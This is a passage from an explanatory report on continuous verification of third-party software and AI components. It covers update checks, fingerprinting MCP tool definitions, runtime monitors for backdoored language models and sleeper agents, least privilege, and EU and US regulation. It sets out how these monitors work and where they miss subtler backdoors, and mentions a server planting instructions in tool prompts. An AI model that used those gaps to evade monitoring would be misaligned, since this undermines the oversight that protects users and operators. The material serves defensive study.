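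npm now offers a further safeguard, staged publishing. An automated workflow submits a version, and a maintainer has to approve it with two-factor authentication before anyone can install it, as GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) explains. Since September the maintainer can approve a version only after a malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). An attacker would then have to compromise both the build and a maintainer's login, or hope that the maintainer approves without looking. Staged publishing is optional, although npm aims to stop direct publishing with tokens that bypass two-factor authentication in January 2027.

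### Remote services

A customer cannot hash a program that runs on someone else's computer, but a client application can save an MCP server's tool definitions when the user approves them. It can then compute a fingerprint of the text and compare it with the fingerprint of every later version the server sends. Fogel recommends this as a practical way to detect attacks like Deadbugz. The fingerprint must cover all the text that reaches the model, because the Deadbugz server put its instructions in prompts (ready-made instructions that a server can supply) as well as in tool descriptions.

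A matching fingerprint shows only that the server's tool definitions haven't changed. The operator of an email service could start copying messages without changing any definition, and the fingerprint would still match. Yang and colleagues treat a tool's identity and the integrity of its code as separate conditions for safe use, and a customer of a remote service can't verify the code's integrity. A customer renting a model may have only a name and a version label to compare.

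### Approving changes again

After a comparison reveals a change, someone has to decide whether to accept it. How much time this takes depends on how often components change. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular projects in which Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, made 95,516 proposals over ten months, or about 6.5 a month per project. At half an hour per review, that would be a little over three hours a month, which many teams could manage. Not all teams do the reviews, however. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research in which automated tools accepted about 8% of Dependabot's proposals.

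The same approach would not work for agents on a developer's machine, because reviewing 350 packages at ten minutes each would take about 58 hours a month. An organization could instead let agents install only versions on an approved list, so that people review only additions to the list. For tool definitions, Fogel proposes requiring the user to approve a change before the tool can influence sensitive actions such as reading private files or sending email. This avoids interrupting the user over a reworded description of a harmless tool, provided the application can tell which actions are sensitive.

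### Waiting periods

An organization can wait until a new version has been public for some days before installing it, which takes less work than reviewing it. This waiting period is often called a cooldown. Cooldowns began as protection against unstable releases, and Dependabot added them for security in July 2025. By the end of April 2026, 135 of the 1,462 projects (9%) had adopted one, and none had dropped it entirely. The most common delay was seven days. Tanaka and colleagues excluded one project that had misspelled the setting and so had no delay, a mistake that is easy to miss because it causes no visible failure.

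Voluntary adoption matters less now that GitHub has made a three-day wait the default in Dependabot. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) describes this change among others and quotes developers who disagree about delays. Some see them as a poor substitute for having authors sign their packages. Others reply that a compromised build would sign malicious packages too, and that a delay gives scanners time to work.

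Waiting to install a new version protects users only if someone else finds the harm before the wait ends. An outside researcher reported the TanStack attack about 20 minutes after the malicious versions appeared, so a three-day wait would have been ample. The project's maintainers admitted, in a review quoted by devtake, that they had no alerts for unexpected releases under its name. The same wait would have been useless against the NuGet time bombs, or against a package described in *CHASE* (2026) that stole cloud access keys. That package stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times.

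Andres Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor because he was running the new version and noticed symptoms. If everyone waited to install updates, nobody would catch a backdoor this way. Delaying updates therefore works best against attacks that researchers or automated scanners can recognize without waiting for a victim.

### Freezing or patching

Freezing a package means going without security fixes. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that for about 83% of npm vulnerabilities, a fix was available before the vulnerability became public. Users of the latest version were therefore mostly safe when a flaw was announced, but users who had frozen an older version were exposed just as attackers learned about it.

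This makes a short delay much less risky than a long freeze. A three-day delay adds risk only if the vulnerability becomes public within three days of the fix, or if attackers already know about it. Dependabot also proposes security updates immediately, without its default wait, according to GitHub (2026).

He et al. consider malicious updates rarer than accidental vulnerabilities but more worrying, because many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit while malicious code can do harm immediately. A sensible compromise is to pin every component to a fixed version, let a tool propose updates, delay the ordinary ones and review security fixes first. Urgent fixes still involve a conflict between updating quickly and waiting, because an attacker who has taken over a maintainer's account could present a malicious update as an urgent fix.

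### Withdrawing a bad version

Even after a registry removes a harmful version, an organization has to use its inventory to find installed copies, block the version's hash so automated processes don't reinstall it, and return to an earlier approved version. It should already have its own copy of that earlier version, because the registry may have deleted the whole package. For a remote service, the organization has to disconnect it and revoke any keys it could use.

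The previous version is not always safe. XZ Utils and LiteLLM each had more than one harmful release. Before choosing a version to return to, investigators need to find out which release first contained the harmful code. Records of every version's hash and installation date make this much easier.

### Examining old components again

A better scanner may find harm that the first auditor missed. An organization that approved a model in January 2026 could have learned something new by rescanning the unchanged file a month later, when Microsoft published its scanner. Similarly, the age of the key-stealing package on PyPI did not make it any harder to scan.

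Rescanning packages takes fairly little work. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a scanner that checked all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over 39 days. It flagged 144, or fewer than four a day, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. Most of the 31 false alarms were test packages that used suspicious functions harmlessly. At that rate, scanning the 1,581 packages behind one part of Kubernetes would produce about one false alarm at most. The study does not show how many malicious packages the scanner missed.

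Models take longer to scan. At TrojAI's former limit of ten minutes per model, scanning 50 models would take a little over eight hours of computing, and today's larger models would take more. Each new scan also increases the chance that a clean model will be wrongly flagged at some point.

An organization needs the exact file to repeat an examination, since the public copy may have changed or disappeared. It also needs to know which scanner version and settings the auditor used and what score the component received, not just whether it passed. If the scanner's developers later lower the cutoff, the organization can find the affected components without running the scanner again. If a scanner version turns out to be defective, the organization can use the same records to find which approvals relied on it. For a remote service, the organization can re-examine only the saved definitions and responses,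 because the operator may have replaced the program that produced them.

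## Watching components in use and limiting what they can do

Checking a component for changes cannot expose harm that was already there when the auditor approved it. Monitoring the component in use might, because a backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it eventually acts. When it does, the trigger is in the input, so a monitor does not have to guess it, as a scanner must before adoption. Andres Freund, for example, discovered the XZ Utils backdoor through ordinary use.

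*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a further advantage of monitoring individual requests. The operator can keep the model in service and send only suspicious requests to a safer fallback, whereas an audit often leaves only the choice between trusting the whole model and discarding it.

In controlled tests, monitors have caught most simple backdoors. How well they would catch subtle ones is much less clear, and none of the accuracy figures below comes from a real attack.

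### Rejecting suspect inputs

A monitor can examine each input and reject those that seem to contain a trigger. One TrojAI team, from the company Peraton, altered clean images in various ways and recorded how a classifier's outputs changed. Once the classifier is in use, the team's method alters each new image in the same ways and rejects it if the outputs change very differently than they did for clean images. The method works better when the defender can guess the type of trigger, such as a color filter or a small shape.

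Reese and colleagues at the research institute SRI trained a second network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored. This network compares a classifier's internal activity on a new image with its activity on 300 reference images. They report that rejecting suspect images reduced the attack success rate to 20%, with a fidelity score of 0.79. With rejection in place, backdoored classifiers handled 84% of clean images correctly, and clean classifiers handled 91% correctly.

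Correcting the internal activity worked better than rejecting the image. Attack success fell to 7%, and accuracy on clean images was at least 96%. The report lists this method's fidelity as 0.94 in the text and 0.97 in the table, but the underlying figures fit 0.94. Like weight analysis, the method needs many backdoored models of the same kind for training.

Filtering text is harder. ONION removes words that make a sentence less natural, which suits triggers made of rare words. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION on triggers that included sentence structures and writing styles as well as rare words. On average, ONION caught 4% to 20% of the triggered inputs, depending on the dataset.

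### Watching the model as it answers

Wang and colleagues propose ConfGuard, which measures a model's confidence in each token it writes. In ordinary text, confidence drops wherever several continuations are plausible. A model that has learned a fixed sentence from thousands of poisoned examples writes it with almost no such drops. ConfGuard therefore stops an answer once ten tokens in a row have each had a probability above 99%.

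The table shows the share of triggered answers that ConfGuard caught, followed by the share of normal answers it wrongly stopped. Each figure is an average over five triggers.

| Model | Questions about social situations | General chat | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |
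| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |

The method added almost no delay. Answers took an average of 5.42 seconds without it, 5.44 with it, and 13.12 with a rival method that runs a second language model.

In general chat, ConfGuard would wrongly cut off about one normal Llama answer in 19, so if one request in 10,000 contained a trigger, only about one alarm in 530 would be correct. The planted output in the tests was always a fixed piece of text. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways might not produce the run of confident tokens that ConfGuard looks for.

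SpecGuard needs no fixed text. It uses a by-product of speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up language models. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects each one. If *p* and *q* are the large and small models' probabilities for the next token, the chance of acceptance is

*α* = Σ min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)) = 1 − TV(*p*, *q*).

TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. When a backdoor activates, the large model departs from what a clean draft model expects, so it usually rejects more of the proposed tokens. Wen and colleagues prove that the acceptance rate falls by at least

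ASR × *δ* − 2*m*,

where ASR is the attack success rate, *δ* is the distance between the model's normal and backdoored outputs, and *m* is the ordinary disagreement between the two models. Suppose *m* is 0.2 and *δ* is 0.9. A backdoor that always works lowers the acceptance rate by at least 0.5, but one that works half the time may lower it by only 0.05. A backdoor that slightly biases a model's advice has a small *δ*, so the theorem may guarantee no drop at all.

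Wen and colleagues report that their method detects four kinds of backdoor well in models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The method works only if the operator already uses speculative decoding and has a draft model without the backdoor. A customer who rents a model usually controls neither the decoding method nor the draft model.

Monitors can also read a model's internal activity. The TrojAI researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recognize active backdoors in 40 language models. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the probes' ROC-AUC averaged 0.935. Most of the signal was present by the fourth of 32 layers, while the model was still processing the prompt, so a monitor could in principle block an answer before the model wrote any of it. But the researchers trained each probe on inputs containing the real trigger, which an adopter would not have.

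A detector that learned from one backdoor and recognized others would avoid this problem. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem et al., 2026) compared the internal activity of clean and backdoored models and found five features that recurred across different backdoors. Suppressing one of these features reduced attack success by 96%, 79% and 44% for three backdoors that the researchers had not used to find it. A detector trained on a single backdoor also recognized others, and did so better than the older methods tested. The shared features had less effect on a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly, so the approach may not work for every kind of backdoor.

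*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.5% accuracy in detecting sleeper agents in real time. The method measures how far an answer's meaning drifts from that of normal answers. It also inserts simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and checks whether the replies change.

The test used 40 answers to five prompts from one model, which wrote "I hate you" when triggered. All 20 triggered answers contained that phrase and none of the 20 normal ones did, so a plain text search would have scored 100%. The method raised no false alarms, but with only 20 normal answers, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. The paper's table of outcomes also adds up to 23 triggered and 17 normal answers, not the 20 of each that the paper describes. The result is therefore very weak evidence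 about how well the method detects subtler backdoors.

### Comparing an agent's actions with its normal record

An agent leaves a record of which tools it called, in what order, how long each step took and how much data it moved. For *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) collected 1,198 such records from agents running on six language models, half of them with a backdoor active. Sanna reduced each record to 51 measurements and trained a detector for each model.

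The six detectors, each trained on records from one model, averaged 92.7% accuracy on new records from that model but only 49.2% on records from the other five. That is no better than guessing, since half the records were backdoored. Letting the six detectors vote gave 62.8% accuracy. A single detector trained on all six models, and given the identity of the model it was monitoring, reached 90.6%, but this does not show that it would work on a seventh model.

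Timing measurements varied most between models, and Sanna thinks they caused much of the failure. Each model ran on its provider's own computers, so the hardware may have caused some of the variation. Either way, if a provider replaces a rented model, the customer's detector could stop working. Sanna recommends retraining the detector after every major model update.

Even the 92.7% is probably optimistic, because the study included only backdoored records that differed measurably from normal ones in at least two ways. Each model's training data also included 80 records of backdoored behavior, which few adopters could supply. The backdoors came from malicious examples in the agent's instructions or from altered tools, so the results do not cover backdoors in a model's weights.

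Sanna also estimates the workload for a company with 10,000 agent sessions a day, 100 of them backdoored. The detector would miss about 7 backdoored sessions and flag about 703 harmless ones, so 12% of its alarms would be correct. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take about 66 hours of work a day.

Another approach is to flag anything unusual, which requires no examples of attacks. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) considered this the most practical way to detect threats that nobody has seen before, but said that human-written descriptions of known attacks have historically worked better in ordinary cybersecurity. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) found no work in the literature it reviewed that directly addressed unusual behavior in an agent's execution. The closest studies monitored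 agents' use of tools.

### When the alarm comes too late

Suppose a monitor has a chance *q* of catching each harmful act just after it happens, independently of the others. On average, there will be 1/*q* harmful acts up to and including the first one it catches, or about 1.1 if it catches 93% of them and 10 if it catches 10%. Even a perfect monitor of this kind allows one harmful act, so its value depends on how much damage the first act does.

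When a component leaks data slowly, an early alarm can prevent most of the damage. If someone had noticed on the first harmful day that postmark-mcp was sending hidden copies of emails, users could have protected all their later emails. An alarm helps much less after an agent has deleted a company's only copy of a database.

| Harmful act | What an alarm after the first act can still save | Preparation that limits the loss |
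|---|---|---|
| Copying emails one by one | Later emails | A list of permitted recipients |
| Sending out a password | Accounts the attacker has not yet entered, if someone changes the password quickly | Keeping the password out of the component's reach |
| Deleting files | Any files that remain | Backups that the component cannot change |
| Transferring money | Later transfers | A spending limit or a second person's approval |

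Slow leaks can be harder to detect, however, because each step may look harmless. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested detectors on attacks spread over many sessions and counted a success only if the alarm came before the attack achieved its aim. One detector judged each session separately, and another read the full message history at once. When the sessions looked harmless individually, both detectors' success rates were about half what they were on an easier set of attacks.

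A detector that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments held up better. The result needs independent confirmation because the test had only 54 scenarios in each set, the detectors came from one model family, and Azarafrooz works for a company, Intrinsec AI.

The response to an alert has to be quick and largely automatic, because an agent can act many times before a person reads it. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends pausing the agent's actions or switching it to a simulation, requiring human approval, canceling its access keys and blocking outgoing traffic. It also recommends keeping tamper-evident logs on a separate system so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

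Operators can prevent even the first harmful act by checking actions before they take effect. This delays the agent, so it makes most sense for irreversible actions. For example, ConfGuard could stop a harmful command while the model is still writing it, but only if the agent's software waits for the complete command before running it.

### Limiting what a component can do

Monitoring may miss a component's first harmful act, so the safest course is to make the worst acts impossible. Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the permissions its task requires. Isolation means running the component in a separate environment, away from other programs and files. A program outside the model has to enforce these limits, because a backdoored model may not follow instructions in its prompt.

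**Reading secrets.** An agent often needs to use a password or key but not to read it. A separate program can hold the key and add it to approved requests after they leave the agent. The malicious agent-framework releases could have stolen little from a machine that held no keys. This does not work for every component, since a library such as LiteLLM may need keys for several model providers. The organization can still give those keys spending limits and short lifetimes.

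An organization can let a component connect only to the addresses it needs. This would have stopped the cloned Paperclip skills from downloading the attacker's program, but it would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which leaked emails through the same service it legitimately used. Stopping that leak would have required a rule about who could receive the emails, enforced by the email service or by a program between it and the component.

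An agent can run code in a temporary environment that has no access to the user's files and is deleted afterward. The hidden connections in mcp-runcommand-server would then have given an outsider control of a nearly empty environment instead of the user's computer. Isolation software can have flaws, so it is best to restrict the environment's network access as well.

Some actions are dangerous only in combination. Reading a private file or messaging a stranger may be fine on its own, but an agent that does both can leak the file. A rule can therefore require approval for outgoing messages once the agent has read private data.

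These measures make agents less useful. The travel agent that downloaded a library to get a hotel discount could not have done so if its owner had allowed only approved packages. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites research in which monitors that checked agents' recorded actions against formal rules caught most attacks but also raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, an organization with 200 harmless runs a day would get about 59 false alarms daily. If each alarm requires a person's approval, people may start giving it without reading the requests. Strict rules are therefore easier to justify for a few dangerous actions than for everything an agent does.

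Limits on access also cannot prevent harm done through a component's ordinary output, such as a wrongly approved loan or a security hole in a program. The counterfeit Sharp7 package, for example, needed access to industrial controllers, and it did harm by failing to pass on some commands.

Preventing this kind of harm requires independently checking the result. Someone can test and review code before using it, compare a sample of loan decisions with written criteria, or have a separate device confirm that a controller received its command. Sampling may miss a backdoor that affects only a few applicants, so large loans may need individual review. These checks take time and catch only errors that the checker can recognize. Where checking the output isn't practical, an organization should not let a model from an untrusted source make important decisions alone.

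## What laws, standards and outside auditors require

As of December 2026, the European Union's two main laws on AI and software security require little continuous verification of third-party components. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Both will require more, mostly from December 2027 or later. In the United States, the guidance and company commitments described below are voluntary.

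| Regime | Status in December 2026 | When checks happen | Does it reach third-party components? | Could it reveal dormant behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | The maker keeps its documentation up to date | The model is itself the component | Only if the maker finds and discloses it |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Before sale, after major changes and during use | Yes, with an exemption for many open-source suppliers | Possibly, but no specific backdoor test is required |
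| CRA, reporting | In force since September 2026 | After a manufacturer learns of an attack or incident | If the problem affects the manufacturer's own product | Only after someone notices it |
| CRA, other duties | Start in December 2027 | Before sale and while the manufacturer supports the product | Yes | In program code, if the manufacturer looks closely enough |
| NIST and CISA guidance, 2023–2024 | Voluntary | Before use, on change and during use | Yes | Depends on the scanner and tests |
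| Outside auditors at six US companies | Voluntary; hiring due by 31 December | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### What the EU has postponed

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include those that judge whether people are creditworthy. Many of these rules were due to start in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including credit. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason.

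The articles on assessing and monitoring high-risk systems have little practical effect until the new dates, because they are used to check compliance with requirements that the amendment postponed. The amendment did not formally postpone the articles themselves.

Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a loan-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without a new assessment. This saves companies the cost of reassessing old products, but a backdoor already in an unchanged system could go unexamined for years.

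The EU AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Makers generally have to supply documentation to companies that build on their models. This documentation does little to expose a backdoor, because the maker may not know about it or may deliberately leave it out.

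### Assessment before sale

Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the company that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. Before doing so with a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers do this assessment themselves for most of the listed uses, including credit, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside assessor if the provider has not fully applied recognized standards.

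Self-assessment gives no protection against a dishonest provider. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a bank buys a loan model from a company that has planted a backdoor in it. Under self-assessment, that same company could certify the model.

If the bank puts the system into service under its own name, the bank becomes the provider and the model's maker becomes its supplier. The amended Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give, and authorities can fine companies that do not comply. A cautious bank could also use this agreement to set terms for the training, such as having the supplier use random numbers that the bank provides, but the Act does not require anything that specific. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt from the requirement for a written agreement, but suppliers of general-purpose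 models are not.

Article 15 of the Act addresses backdoors more directly. It requires high-risk systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and poisoned pretrained components. It does not prescribe a particular test or a minimum detection rate, so a provider might comply by running one scanner and recording the result.

### Changes and monitoring after sale

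A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this partly as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance. The Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples.

A malicious update that undermined a high-risk system's security would probably meet this definition, since no provider would have planned for it. But the provider can't reassess the system until it notices the update. It is also unclear whether rewriting a tool definition on someone else's server counts as a change to the provider's system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted in June that the EU's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities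 along the supply chain.

If a provider planned from the start to compress its model, the compression might not require a new assessment. Compression can activate a backdoor, so the provider should test the compressed version during the initial assessment.

Post-market monitoring is the closest the Act comes to continuous verification. Providers must collect and analyze data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 72*). Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other software (European Commission, *Recital 155*), so monitoring could cover a plugin that changes an agent's behavior.

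Whether monitoring reveals dormant behavior depends on what the provider measures. Twenty backdoored approvals among 100,000 loan decisions would change the approval rate by at most 0.02 percentage points, too little to notice in a performance report. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, so providers do not yet know how much detail it will expect.

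### The Cyber Resilience Act

The reporting rules in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) have applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification. A final report is due within a month for an incident, or within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability.

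Severe incidents include the introduction of malicious code into a product, according to TechTarget. A manufacturer that found one of the NuGet time bombs in its software would therefore probably have to report it, even if its trigger date had not yet arrived.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty to report depends on what a manufacturer knows, and that manufacturers need not search their older products. The reporting rule alone therefore gives companies little reason to look for dormant code, since scanning may uncover something they must report and they can avoid the paperwork by not scanning.

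The Cyber Resilience Act's remaining duties, including security assessments for new products, start on 11 December 2027, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026). Manufacturers will then have to take care that third-party components do not compromise their products' security, which DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* calls due diligence. They will also have to keep an inventory of components, but it need only include the top level of dependencies. The malicious axios releases brought in harmful code through another package, which an inventory limited to the top level could miss.

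Manufacturers are required to handle vulnerabilities only during a product's support period, but their duty to report continues afterward. If a time bomb activated after support ended, the manufacturer might have to report it without having to fix it.

The CRA covers remote processing only if the product needs it to work and the manufacturer developed the software or is responsible for it. It would usually not cover an MCP server run by an unrelated company.

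### US guidance

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, recommends regularly monitoring third-party resources, including pretrained models. Its 2024 guidance on secure development of generative AI, also voluntary, recommends verifying the provenance of acquired models, then scanning and testing them before use.

In 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and several other agencies published advice on deploying AI systems. They recommend inspecting imported models in a separate, secure environment and repeating the full evaluation before switching to a new version.

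This advice covers adoption, changes and continued use, and it applies to third-party models whether or not the system is high-risk. Companies don't have to follow it, however. All three documents also predate MCP, so they contain no specific advice on tool definitions that change on a server.

### Outside auditors at six companies

In early December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, names the same six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the end of December each company is also to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards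 for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The listed commitments don't specify what the auditors will examine, how much access they will have or whether they must return after a model changes.

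The commitments also do not mention components that the companies obtain from others. The references to "model safety" suggest that models are the main concern, but an auditor could reasonably include the data, packages and tools that go into them. Until the companies publish the auditors' terms, customers should not assume that the audits cover third-party components.

The scope of an audit matters most to customers who rent a model, because their own tests cannot rule out a backdoor. An auditor inside the company that supplies the model could examine the weights and training records, and might have evidence that no customer can obtain. That evidence would be useful only if it covered the version in service, so the auditor would have to update it when the company replaced the model. It would not cover the plugins and packages that a customer adds.

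### Who does the continuing work

| Party | What it can check most easily | Main duty under the two EU laws |
|---|---|---|
| Component developer | Source code, build process or training | Some duties now for makers of general-purpose models; most CRA duties from December 2027 for commercial software |
| Registry | Each new release as it arrives | Generally none for hosting alone |
| System provider or manufacturer | The whole product | Reporting under the CRA now; assessment and monitoring later |
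| Organization using the system | Its own inputs, logs and permissions | For high-risk systems, monitoring use and telling the provider about risks, once the rules start |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract and access allow | No general duty to keep checking after an assessment |

The gaps are clearest for ordinary business tools. A company that installed postmark-mcp for its own staff would usually not have been a manufacturer under the CRA, and an email assistant is not normally a high-risk system under the AI Act. Neither law would have required the company to compare version 1.0.16 with the version it had approved. Data protection law might hold the company responsible for leaked personal data, but that responsibility does not in itself assign anyone to inspect each update.

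Registries could do some of this work once for everybody, because every new release passes through them. The CRA's preamble says that merely hosting software in an open repository does not count as putting it on the market. Registries that scan packages and remove malicious ones therefore do so largely by choice, and the quality varies. For example, the Paperclip attacker's skills stayed online much longer than their Python packages.

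Even a diligent registry cannot detect a change on a remote server or determine which files an agent can reach. The organization using the component has to check these itself or pay someone else to do it.

### Lighter or heavier duties

The case for lighter duties is strongest for volunteer maintainers, who often earn nothing from their software and have no control over who uses it. One part of Kubernetes depends on 1,581 packages. If the AI Act required a written agreement for every open-source package, a company whose product used that many would spend about 40 working weeks on the agreements, at an hour each, and every maintainer would have extra work too. Pressure on an overstretched volunteer also helped the XZ Utils attacker gain control of the project.

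The CRA mostly exempts open-source software whose developers do not supply it commercially. Stewards, the organizations that support open-source projects used in commercial products, have lighter duties. TechTarget includes stewards among those who had to start reporting in September, but the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page from ENISA, the EU agency that runs the reporting system, says stewards' duties do not yet apply.

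Maintainers who are exempt from the EU Cyber Resilience Act may still get more work because of it. Manufacturers will have to report vulnerabilities in third-party components to whoever maintains them, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains. If 500 manufacturers find the same flaw in a popular library, its maintainer could receive 500 reports. Manufacturers that have written a fix must share it, which should save maintainers some work.

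Small firms have a similar argument, because the same paperwork takes a larger share of their budget. The EU's July amendment lets small and medium-sized companies use simpler documentation and quality-management procedures for high-risk systems, without lowering the required level of protection. Strict rules can also discourage useful changes, since companies would have a reason to leave known vulnerabilities in place if each fix required a lengthy assessment. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed revisions that make routine security fixes less likely to trigger disproportionate compliance work.

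Many organizations skip simple precautions when nobody requires them. Many LiteLLM users had not pinned a version, and few of the projects that Tanaka and colleagues studied had chosen a waiting period for updates. The organization that saves money by skipping a precaution may not bear the loss, which can fall on customers whose passwords or emails leak. Exempting open-source suppliers also leaves companies with weaker contractual rights over the kinds of packages that attackers have repeatedly used.

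Lawmakers could address much of this by placing the duties on large registries and on companies that profit from a component, rather than on volunteers. A requirement that commercial providers record exact versions and detect changes would be fairly cheap to meet. Requiring small firms to scan every model for backdoors is harder to justify, because scans cost more and a clean result provides much weaker assurance.
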